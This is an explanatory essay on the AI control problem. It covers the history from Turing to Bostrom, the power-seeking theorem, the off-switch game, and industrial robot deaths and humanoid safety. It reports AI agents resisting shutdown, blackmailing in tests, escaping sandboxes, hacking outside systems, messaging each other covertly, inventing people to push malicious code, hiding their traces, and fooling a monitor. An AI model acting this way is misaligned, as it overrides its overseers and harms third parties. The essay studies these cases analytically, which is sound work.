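When people block a goal-directed system, such as the swarm of AI agents in Amodei's warning, it might well look for another way to reach its target. A reactor doesn't respond this way when operators insert the control rods. If a goal-directed system can predict that people will intervene, it can also plan around the intervention.

### What Turing, Wiener and Good expected

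In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Turing predicted that machines able to learn from experience would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk that year, he imagined people keeping such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He explained why machines might become able to take control, but not why they would try to.

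Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) came closer to giving a reason. He first disputed the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. He cited an IBM checkers program that learned from past games by changing how much weight it gave to factors such as pieces gained or lost. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the aim and the factors but could no longer foresee the moves.

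Wiener thought a learning machine might be too fast for its owner to correct. An owner with a working off switch may still not know when to use it, just as a patient with ataxia has sound muscles but falls because he cannot feel where his legs are. The owner might also have given the machine the wrong purpose. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. A machine that learned from war games might likewise win on points but leave its country destroyed. If people cannot interfere in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

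The two dangers are worst in combination, because a fast machine leaves people less time to correct a badly chosen purpose. Wiener's example of a bottle factory has both faults. Its owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with unsold bottles, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Still, the factory would stop if he cut the power, and the sorcerer's broom would stop if the apprentice knew the word. Wiener came closest to describing a machine that resists control when he compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought no slave could be completely both.

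I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added in 1965 that people might lose control quickly. He imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

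Good was describing a chain reaction in design, in which improvements multiply only if each one leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. He didn't show that this would happen, and it won't if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes progress in automating AI research, which could speed up a loss of control, but we can't infer from this progress whether the process would keep accelerating.

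### Why almost any goal is a reason to keep running

In 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a machine whose only goal is to win at chess. It cannot win if somebody switches it off, and it will probably play better with more computers. Omohundro argued that, unless its makers take precautions, it will therefore resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources, even though none of this is part of its goal.

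In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, which are means to something else. He called this idea instrumental convergence. The instrumental goals he listed were staying in existence, keeping their present goals, thinking better, improving their technology and gaining resources. An agent could pursue all of these without fearing death or wanting power for its own sake.

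The strongest chess programs today don't resist being switched off. They choose only among legal moves and have no representation of the off switch. So the argument that a machine with a goal has a reason to resist applies only to a machine that can predict that people will switch it off and can act to prevent it. Even then, the machine might not resist, because resistance could fail or hinder its goal more than help it.

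Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the idea into a theorem in 2021. For example, suppose a machine can end up in one of four final states, switched off or in state A, B or C. If a goal gives each state a different value, there are 24 ways to assign those four values to the states. "Switched off" gets the highest value in 6 of them. In the other 18, the machine does best by staying on. If it has 99 alternatives to being off instead of three, staying on is best in 99 cases out of 100.

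The theorem covers a much wider class of problems, in which each action moves the machine from one state to another with known probabilities. If the options have the right kind of symmetry and the machine gives enough weight to the distant future, then for most goals the best actions are those that keep more final states within reach. Turner and colleagues call this seeking power, by which they mean keeping options open rather than ruling over people.

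The mathematics is sound, but it describes a machine that always finds the best plan, which no trained system does. It also counts every way of distributing the values equally, whereas developers do not pick goals at random and can reward a system for stopping when asked. The count also depends on how we divide up the future. If we list only two outcomes, "task finished" and "switched off", the result is one half instead of 99 out of 100. Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as evidence about the systems that companies train. The theorem shows that avoiding shutdown needs no special explanation in a good enough planner, but it does not show that real systems will avoid shutdown.

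### When a machine should let people switch it off

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley asked whether a goal-directed machine could have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their off-switch game, the machine's goal is to satisfy its user's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, or it can propose the action and give the user a chance to switch it off.

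Suppose the action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

A user who never makes mistakes would allow the good action and block the bad one, which is worth 0. Deferring to this user is therefore worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

So the machine does better by deferring, because the user's decision tells it something that it didn't know. But people do make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one, deferring is worth

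0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. A user who errs more often than that makes things worse by intervening, so the machine should act without waiting.

The limit shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. It therefore defers only if the user errs less than about 2 percent of the time. A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a user who never errs.

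That is a problem if the machine is overconfident. Suppose the true probability is 0.8, the machine estimates it at 0.99, and the user errs 5 percent of the time. The machine will act at once and get an average of 4, when deferring would have given 7.4. People need the off switch most when the machine is wrong, but a machine that is overconfident in this way has no incentive to leave the decision to them.

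The game also assumes that the machine shares the user's interests. If a misaligned machine gains 10 from the action whether or not the user benefits, it has nothing to learn from the user's decision. It never gains by deferring, and it may gain by misleading the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a reason for a machine to accept correction if it is well-meaning and uncertain, but it is hard to guarantee that any real machine will meet both conditions.

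### What tests had shown by early 2026

Researchers began to look for resistance in real models. Anthropic found that leading models would resort to blackmail and corporate espionage in invented office scenarios. In the best-known scenario, from 2025, an AI agent with access to a company's e-mail learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The company has since reported large improvements in newer models.

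Also in 2025, Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were simply unsure which instruction took priority, and found that the sabotage stopped when the prompt made clear that the shutdown did. Palisade later reported that several models still sometimes interfered after being explicitly told not to.

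Such behaviour also occurred outside staged tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for a report on early 2026, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent acted clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went too far and engaged in some form of deception. The catalogue cannot be used to work out how often agents fail, because it does not include the tasks that went well.

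Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, looking for eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", their term for evidence that exists but has serious weaknesses, not an estimate of probability. The broadest evidence was for strategic deception. The only two studies of autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself to new computers without help, had conflicting results. The evidence weighed slightly against models understanding their own situation.

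The main weakness of the 19 studies was that none gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues add that for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence. Biologists have the same difficulty with mirror bacteria, because the most direct test would create the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, noted that some models could now tell a test from real use and learn to hide plans to cheat, but concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether today's abilities would lead to a loss of control.

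### The incidents of July 2026

That summer, agents acted against real organisations without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several released and unreleased models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out of their test environments. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test.

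OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents that should have worked alone had been leaving messages for each other since May, and one internal team noticed some of this. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what it meant. They closed one route, rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. By 8 July, agents had found another way to exchange messages and regained internet access.

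Over the next few days the agents divided up the work and shared what they found. One agent paused because it judged that attacking a real company was outside its task. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A security alert exposed the activity on 19 July. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training. The agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but no data from OpenAI's customers.

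Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, with internet access deliberately switched on and some of the models' usual safeguards off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

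In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity, and its investigation has found no resulting harm outside the test. AISI adds that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier.

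By September, Anthropic had also identified four incidents since January in which Claude models got into outside systems during its cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then reached a real security company's database. In another, an unreleased model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it worked out that they were real. That it stopped may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from various points.

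### Smaller cases disclosed in October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes a further set of cases of four kinds: using a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a fee or a token, and getting around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and says they had minimal effect.

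Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports a strange incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was filling in sample text and not trying to deceive anyone. The company has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the White House now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

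Wiener's worry about not knowing when to turn a machine off describes these cases well.

| What happened in 2026 | When it began | When people discovered it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 10–11 July | 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the model away |
| Agents in AISI's exercise targeted real people | 25 July | 28 July | AISI stopped every run within about an hour |
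| An early Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems | January | By early September | Anthropic found it in old records and notified those affected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | The police had already marked the tip as spam |

In AISI's case, sensing took three days and intervention took about an hour. In the other cases, sensing took longer, up to about seven months. These delays were longer than at Knight Capital, where staff could see that something was wrong during the 45 minutes in which the firm lost the money.

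### Were the agents just too persistent?

Many people read these incidents as overzealous work on an assigned task. Anthropic's September assessment called its models' behaviour reckless but found that they worked only on their assigned exercises, although in some cases they tried to stop, and found no evidence of any further goal. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) drew much the same conclusion about OpenAI's agents too. In October, Anthropic also described most of the newer cases as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

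OpenAI's figures fit this reading. Its test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. Many agents already had the right answer but thought the test also checked how they had found it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face for days. The version OpenAI was using did not check this, and the extra effort gained them nothing. In Anthropic's January incident, the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

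The evidence for over-persistence is good, and it counts against the idea that the agents had a hidden ambition, but not against instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess machine has no hidden ambition either. It seeks computers to help it win at chess, just as OpenAI's agents sought passwords to help them pass a test. According to OpenAI, some agents turned from their own tasks to gathering access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Nobody gave them that goal, so in this limited sense it was their own.

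In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Persistence alone does not explain why Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the rest of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning favoured interpretations that allowed it to continue.

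The off-switch game shows why such a bias matters. A system that overestimates the chance that its action is harmless has too little reason to stop and ask, even if its intentions are good. Anthropic edited the record of the incident to make the real-world setting clearer and restarted the model from there. The model then mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The bias can also affect safeguards. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors, tested on the episode afterwards, missed the problem because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the setting was fake.

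Neither OpenAI nor AISI describes an agent that tried to prevent people from ending its run. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it tested them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The companies had removed many of their ordinary protections for these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how often the public would encounter such behaviour.

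Not all newer models have improved. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the later Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. But in September AISI found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through shared software more often than the company's earlier models.

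*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on Wiener's legacy, warns that people who imagine an opponent that anticipates every move and escapes from every container have already assumed their conclusion that nothing can stop it. The agents of 2026 were less capable than that. They got in each other's way, misunderstood their own test and failed to fool a careful volunteer. But they also found a way around OpenAI's first repair almost immediately, so we should not assume that the next one will hold.

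### Thermostats, snails and corporations

Machines simpler than AI agents also adjust when something blocks them. A thermostat, the simplest example, keeps the heating on longer if somebody opens a window. But it has only that one response, and it cannot predict that a person reaching for its switch will affect the room's temperature. Wiener's checkers program had many responses, though all were moves on a board. A machine becomes harder to correct as its range of responses grows, and much harder once it can predict and influence what people will do.

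Animals have a wide range of responses, and people have often released them to do a job. In 1977 officials on the Pacific island of Moorea introduced the rosy wolfsnail, a predator, to control the giant African snail, which was eating crops. A wolfsnail hunts by following slime trails, and if it loses one it looks for another. It ate the island's small native tree snails instead, and within about ten years they had almost disappeared from the wild. The officials wanted fewer African snails but the wolfsnail wanted any snail it could catch, so their goals were misaligned in the ordinary sense of the word, even though no machine was involved.

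Nobody could remove the wolfsnails once they had spread, and Australia has had the same trouble with the cane toad, which officials brought to Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across the north of the country. Toads at the front have evolved longer legs, and the front now moves several times as fast as it once did. But toads cannot foresee or study people's plans to get rid of them, so people can keep trying new methods.

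Releasing a species to control a pest can work very well. In the 1920s Australia imported a South American moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun an area the size of Britain. Scientists first tested whether the caterpillars would eat other plants. Within about a decade the moth had destroyed most of the cactus, and it did little other damage because Australia has no native cacti. In 1989 the same moth reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti, although its appetite is the same as it was in Australia. An AI system's goal can likewise be harmless in one setting and do damage in another, which is a good reason not to rely too much on how the system behaves in a test.

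Corporations are a closer comparison because they can plan. A company may exist to sell cars, but it also has reasons to survive, raise money and oppose laws that would restrict it. Organisations sometimes put survival ahead of their original purpose. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded in 1938 to fight polio, turned to birth defects after vaccines had largely beaten the disease. That was probably a good use of a working charity, but it doesn't quite fit Bostrom's list, because the charity kept going but changed its goal.

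People can also lose control of corporations. The makers of leaded petrol, for instance, delayed regulation for decades. But a corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order or report a crime, and it cannot act much faster than they do. Courts can fine it, break it up or close it. An AI agent works faster, its operator can run many copies at once, and it has no staff who might object. The refusals among OpenAI's agents are a partial exception, but they came from separate runs of the same few models. A flaw in one model's training could affect all of its copies, while a company's employees are unlikely to all share the same flaw.

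A corporation can also behave well only while inspectors are watching. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Evaluators could similarly monitor how AI agents behave in everyday use. But a car does little damage while researchers measure its emissions, whereas an AI system that waited for real use before escaping control might do its damage before evaluators had finished measuring its behaviour.

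## Whether having a body makes a difference

A body lets a machine hit or crush people. Industrial robots have killed workers this way since 1979, decades before anyone connected them to a capable AI. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 had no bodies, so they could not injure anyone this way.

### What industrial robots have done

The first known case of a robot killing a person occurred on 25 January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where one-ton carts with mechanical arms fetched parts from tall storage racks. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) recounts that workers decided the system was running too slowly, and Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into a rack to help. A cart hit him in the head and killed him instantly. The cart kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. His family argued that the robot had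 no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million (Computer History Museum, *What Happened on January 25th*).

The cart had not disobeyed anyone. It would presumably have made the same movement if the rack had been empty.

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched official records and found 41 deaths in those 26 years. In 34 cases the robot was fixed in one place, and in 32 it struck the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne cites a case in which a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed them.

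People die in much the same way when they reach into a stalled conveyor or press without cutting the power. The main remedy is also the same: switching the machine off and locking the switch before going near it. Being set in motion by a sensor is more typical of robots. In another of Layne's cases, something accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck a worker.

Layne thinks the search missed some deaths because it relied on words such as "robot" in short descriptions of each accident. NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 deaths over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. On either count, robots cause well under 1 percent of deaths from machinery. Machines of all kinds kill about 770 American workers a year, according to LexisNexis (2015), which cites Marsh and Fosbroke's *Trends of Occupational Fatalities Involving Machines*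 (2015).

This doesn't prove robots are safer than other machines, because there are far fewer of them and many work behind fences. But deaths per robot have probably fallen. Between 1993 and 2017, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, while Layne found 19 American deaths in the first half of the study period and 22 in the second. We would need American robot numbers to be sure.

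### A forklift and an AI agent

Suppose a laser-guided forklift in a warehouse and an AI agent on the same company's network both start doing something the company doesn't want.

| | Forklift | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About as fast as a person can run | Can issue commands faster than staff can check them |
| Copying | A factory has to build another | An operator can start another copy in seconds |
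| Reach | One building | Any connected system that it can get into |
| Energy | A battery that needs regular charging | Mains power in a data centre, for as long as somebody pays |
| Shutdown | Press the stop button, or wait for the battery to run down | Cut off its access or power, once somebody knows where it is running |

Copying an AI system to new computers is harder than the table suggests, though it would still be far quicker than building a forklift. Moving a one-terabyte model over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, and the copy then needs specialised chips to run on.

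The agent also has a body of sorts, because it runs on computers that somebody can unplug. But it is harder to know which computers those are than to find the forklift, which anyone in the warehouse can see. Once Britain's AI Security Institute noticed what its agents were doing in July 2026, it could stop them quickly because it controlled the exercise. If they had copied themselves to other organisations' computers, each owner would have had to find and remove the copies, as with the Morris worm.

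On all five points, then, a body makes a machine easier to control, but it also lets the machine use force. A forklift can kill someone in a second, whereas a company can often restore deleted files from a backup. Software can injure people only through something else, such as a person it deceives or equipment it takes over, like a forklift.

A body may matter even more for how long a machine could stay out of control. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and people still do most of the work of providing them. An AI system without robots could still do permanent harm, for instance by helping someone release a disease, but it would probably not run for long without people to maintain it. To keep control permanently, it would need either people who kept working for it or robots that could replace them.

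### When general AI models direct robots

Engineers could make older industrial robots fairly safe because they knew every movement in advance. They worked out how far an arm could swing and put a fence around that space. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) explains why this no longer works for robots directed by foundation models, the general AI models behind chatbots. If someone tells such a robot to clean up a spill in the kitchen, it interprets the room, works out what the person wants and makes up a plan. Because the plan doesn't exist beforehand, engineers can't check it or fence off the space the robot will move through.

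A robot also has to judge the situation. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb, no matter who asks. But pouring boiling water takes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on someone's hand, so a list of forbidden movements is not enough for a robot. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes research by Barez and others that recommends checks at several stages, in case one fails. The researchers had found that people could talk AI-directed robots into dangerous actions that the robots refused when asked directly.

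Machine learning has also replaced much of the engineering behind robot movement. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) reports that neural networks trained in simulation now handle a humanoid robot's balance and coordination and keep it from bumping into things. Engineers once did this with simplified equations that, for example, treated a leg as an upside-down pendulum.

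Humanoid robots have improved quickly. When Elon Musk announced one for Tesla in 2021, he said it would be weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from. In 2026 another company's humanoid finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. Hardly anyone could outrun it for long at that speed, about 25 kilometres per hour. But it ran on a mapped track, in its own lane, with a support crew behind it, and those conditions are much more predictable than a kitchen.

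The most immediate danger from humanoids is that they fall over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that the average model is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, and that nearly all have hard shells. A robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its balance, so if it fails or someone cuts its power, it may collapse on a child or a pet. Switching off a runaway machine is the simplest way to stop it, but with a humanoid this can create a new hazard, much as it would with an aircraft.

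Safety standards are only beginning to deal with this. A draft standard from ISO, the international standards body, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that could become unstable without power. Its developers hope to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (in Korean). The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public and excludes household and military robots. ISO is separately revising its 12-year-old standard for personal care robots, but technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee complains that the revision sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026).

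China's industry ministry said in July 2026 that the country had developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half of the world's total, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that China's own humanoid standard requires an emergency stop, limits on force, and a safe response, such as freezing or slowly lowering the arms, when the robot loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation. Freezing is a good response for an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over. The rule for unfamiliar situations also depends on the robot recognising that a situation is unfamiliar.

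Barez proposes safeguards that work even when the AI is wrong, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. This seems like the right approach, although the brake on a two-legged robot would also have to keep the robot from falling on someone.

Armies have a reason to build robots that are hard to stop. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that can finish its mission alone is more useful. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled attack drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at bombers on several air bases. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI. But an army cannot call back its own drone once the signal is lost.

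A landmine has no AI, but an army cannot call it back, and it may kill someone decades after a war. A small drone's battery usually runs out in less than an hour, but the drone is more dangerous in another way because it can fly in search of targets. Armed robots, unlike software alone, could also replace soldiers who might refuse orders.

### The uncanny valley

A body can also affect how people feel about a machine, especially if it looks human. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until the resemblance is close but imperfect. Then people suddenly feel uneasy, and they warm to the robots again only when the resemblance is almost complete. He called this dip the uncanny valley. One of his examples was an artificial hand that looks real until somebody shakes it and finds it limp and cold.

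Mori drew the curve without measurements, and later evidence for it is mixed. In 2016 Maya Mathur and David Reichling asked people to rate the faces of 80 real robots. As the faces became more human, their likability rose, fell and rose again, much as Mori had guessed. But in a 2009 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, people who met a robot copy of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro did not like it significantly less than people who met Ishiguro liked him. In a 2015 review, Jari Kätsyri and colleagues found little support for a general uncanny valley. They found better support for the narrower idea that people dislike mismatched features, such as greatly enlarged eyes in an otherwise realistic face.

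Even real unease about machines may have little to do with losing control. In 2012 Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people were more unnerved by a machine that seemed able to feel than by one that seemed able to plan and act. A machine that could feel but not act would not threaten anyone's control. The finding held even for a computer people knew only from a written description, so a humanlike body was not necessary.

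The robots in *R.U.R.* look human and also rebel, so we cannot tell from the play which of the two frightened its audience. The experiments with shopping and banking AI are better evidence, because people were more suspicious of a more autonomous system even though it had no body. A humanlike body may even make people less careful. Prather and Keller warn that it leads people to expect more intelligence and emotional understanding than the robot has, and so to trust it too much.

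### Is it wrong to want full control of a humanlike robot?

In *A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom or what, whereas most writers on AI assume that more control is better. People admire self-control and a violinist's control of the violin, but they think it wrong for one person to have complete control over another. If a robot looks and behaves like a person, wanting complete control over it may therefore be wrong too.

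Nyholm is concerned about what controlling a humanlike robot would represent. He doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, so he isn't worried that the robot would suffer. He compares such control to violence against a humanlike robot, which can seem to glorify violence against people. In his example, an owner who demanded total obedience from Erica, a robot that Ishiguro designed to look like a woman, would be acting out something deeply immoral, even if nobody was harmed.

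Humanlike robots create a dilemma in which it may be dangerous not to control them and distasteful to control them completely. Reactors and power grids do not raise this problem, because controlling them does not represent dominating another person. Nyholm proposes that we avoid making robots humanlike without a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children, and otherwise treat AI systems as extensions of ourselves, so that controlling them is a kind of self-control. He adds that Ishiguro could control his robot copy without the same discomfort, but that most of us would hate a stranger to own an obedient copy of us.

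Another philosopher, Daniela Vacek, replied in 2023 that hardly anyone wants complete control. Even a jealous partner who wants to decide what someone wears and whom they meet does not want to decide how often they blink. Complete control of a robot would also defeat the purpose of building one that can act for itself. Vacek accepts that "considerable" control is enough to raise Nyholm's dilemma, but denies that considerable control over a person is always wrong. Parents have such control over their children, employers over staff and generals over soldiers, within limits that depend on the role. An employer can insist that staff do their work properly but should not interfere with their religion. Nyholm would therefore have to explain why owning a humanlike robot is more like being a controlling partner than a reasonable employer.

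Nyholm could answer that employees agree to the job, get paid and can leave, and that parents are supposed to act for the child's benefit and give up control as the child grows up. A robot's owner controls it permanently and for the owner's own benefit, which looks more like slavery. This difference weakens Vacek's comparison, but it does not show that representing slavery is wrong. Actors represent it whenever a theatre puts on *R.U.R.*, and few people would object to the production for that reason. Evidence that people who give orders to humanlike robots start to treat other people worse would be a better reason for concern, but Nyholm offers none, as his argument is purely theoretical.

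His practical advice is easier to accept than the argument behind it. For many jobs, a robot on a wide, wheeled base would work as well as one on two legs. It would also look less like a servant and be much less likely to fall on someone when they switched it off.

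## Whether advanced AI is an exception or a normal technology

Nyholm's advice to make robots less humanlike assumes that people will keep choosing which machines to build and how to use them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend that assumption for AI as a whole. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades. Their critics reply that a machine able to outthink people would have no precedent, so we can learn little about it from our experience with electricity.

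"Normal" is a slightly unfortunate word for this position. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI to transform mental work as earlier machines transformed physical work. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objects that anything on the scale of electricity still sounds pretty abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor's important claim is that people can keep control of advanced AI without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough.

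### Why they expect people to stay in control

"AI as Normal Technology" argues in part that AI's effects will take time to arrive. After researchers invent a method, somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. The large gains came about 40 years after the first central power station, once owners had redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

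People move even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, often for good reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who doesn't yet suspect it.

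Narayanan and Kapoor also separate what a system is capable of from how much power it has to change the world. Many safety researchers assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they try to give them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining power. They mostly propose methods from ordinary engineering and computer security, such as giving a system only the access its task needs, stopping it automatically at a preset limit and making its actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve things without looking, or would lose out to a competitor who skipped the step.

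Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much access. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, and its makers would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with something important.

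This works well when a machine makes visible mistakes, but less well when it behaves well only during testing, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. People will come to trust such a machine just as they would a safe one. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception an engineering problem and point out that the people looking for it have advantages, including the ability to examine the inside of the system. They are right, but engineers may not solve the problem in time.

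### How the predictions have done

The economic prediction has done well so far, and even some critics accept it. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's danger. But he noted in May 2026 that American unemployment was below 5 percent, growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens rejects the idea that AI is a tool but allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the labour market. One year is a very short test of a claim about decades, though, and these figures would look much the same if the disruption were only delayed.

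In the July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that companies have been slow to hand work over to AI agents partly because the agents are not reliable enough. An agent that scores 70 percent might complete the same 70 percent of tasks every time, or it might fail at any task three times in ten. A company can safely use the first agent for the tasks that agent does well, but it has to check everything the second one does. Narayanan's team found that models released over roughly two years had become much more accurate, while their reliability had risen by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

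Scott Alexander, in a 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objected that many doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to decide. If so, institutions slow official adoption more than actual use.

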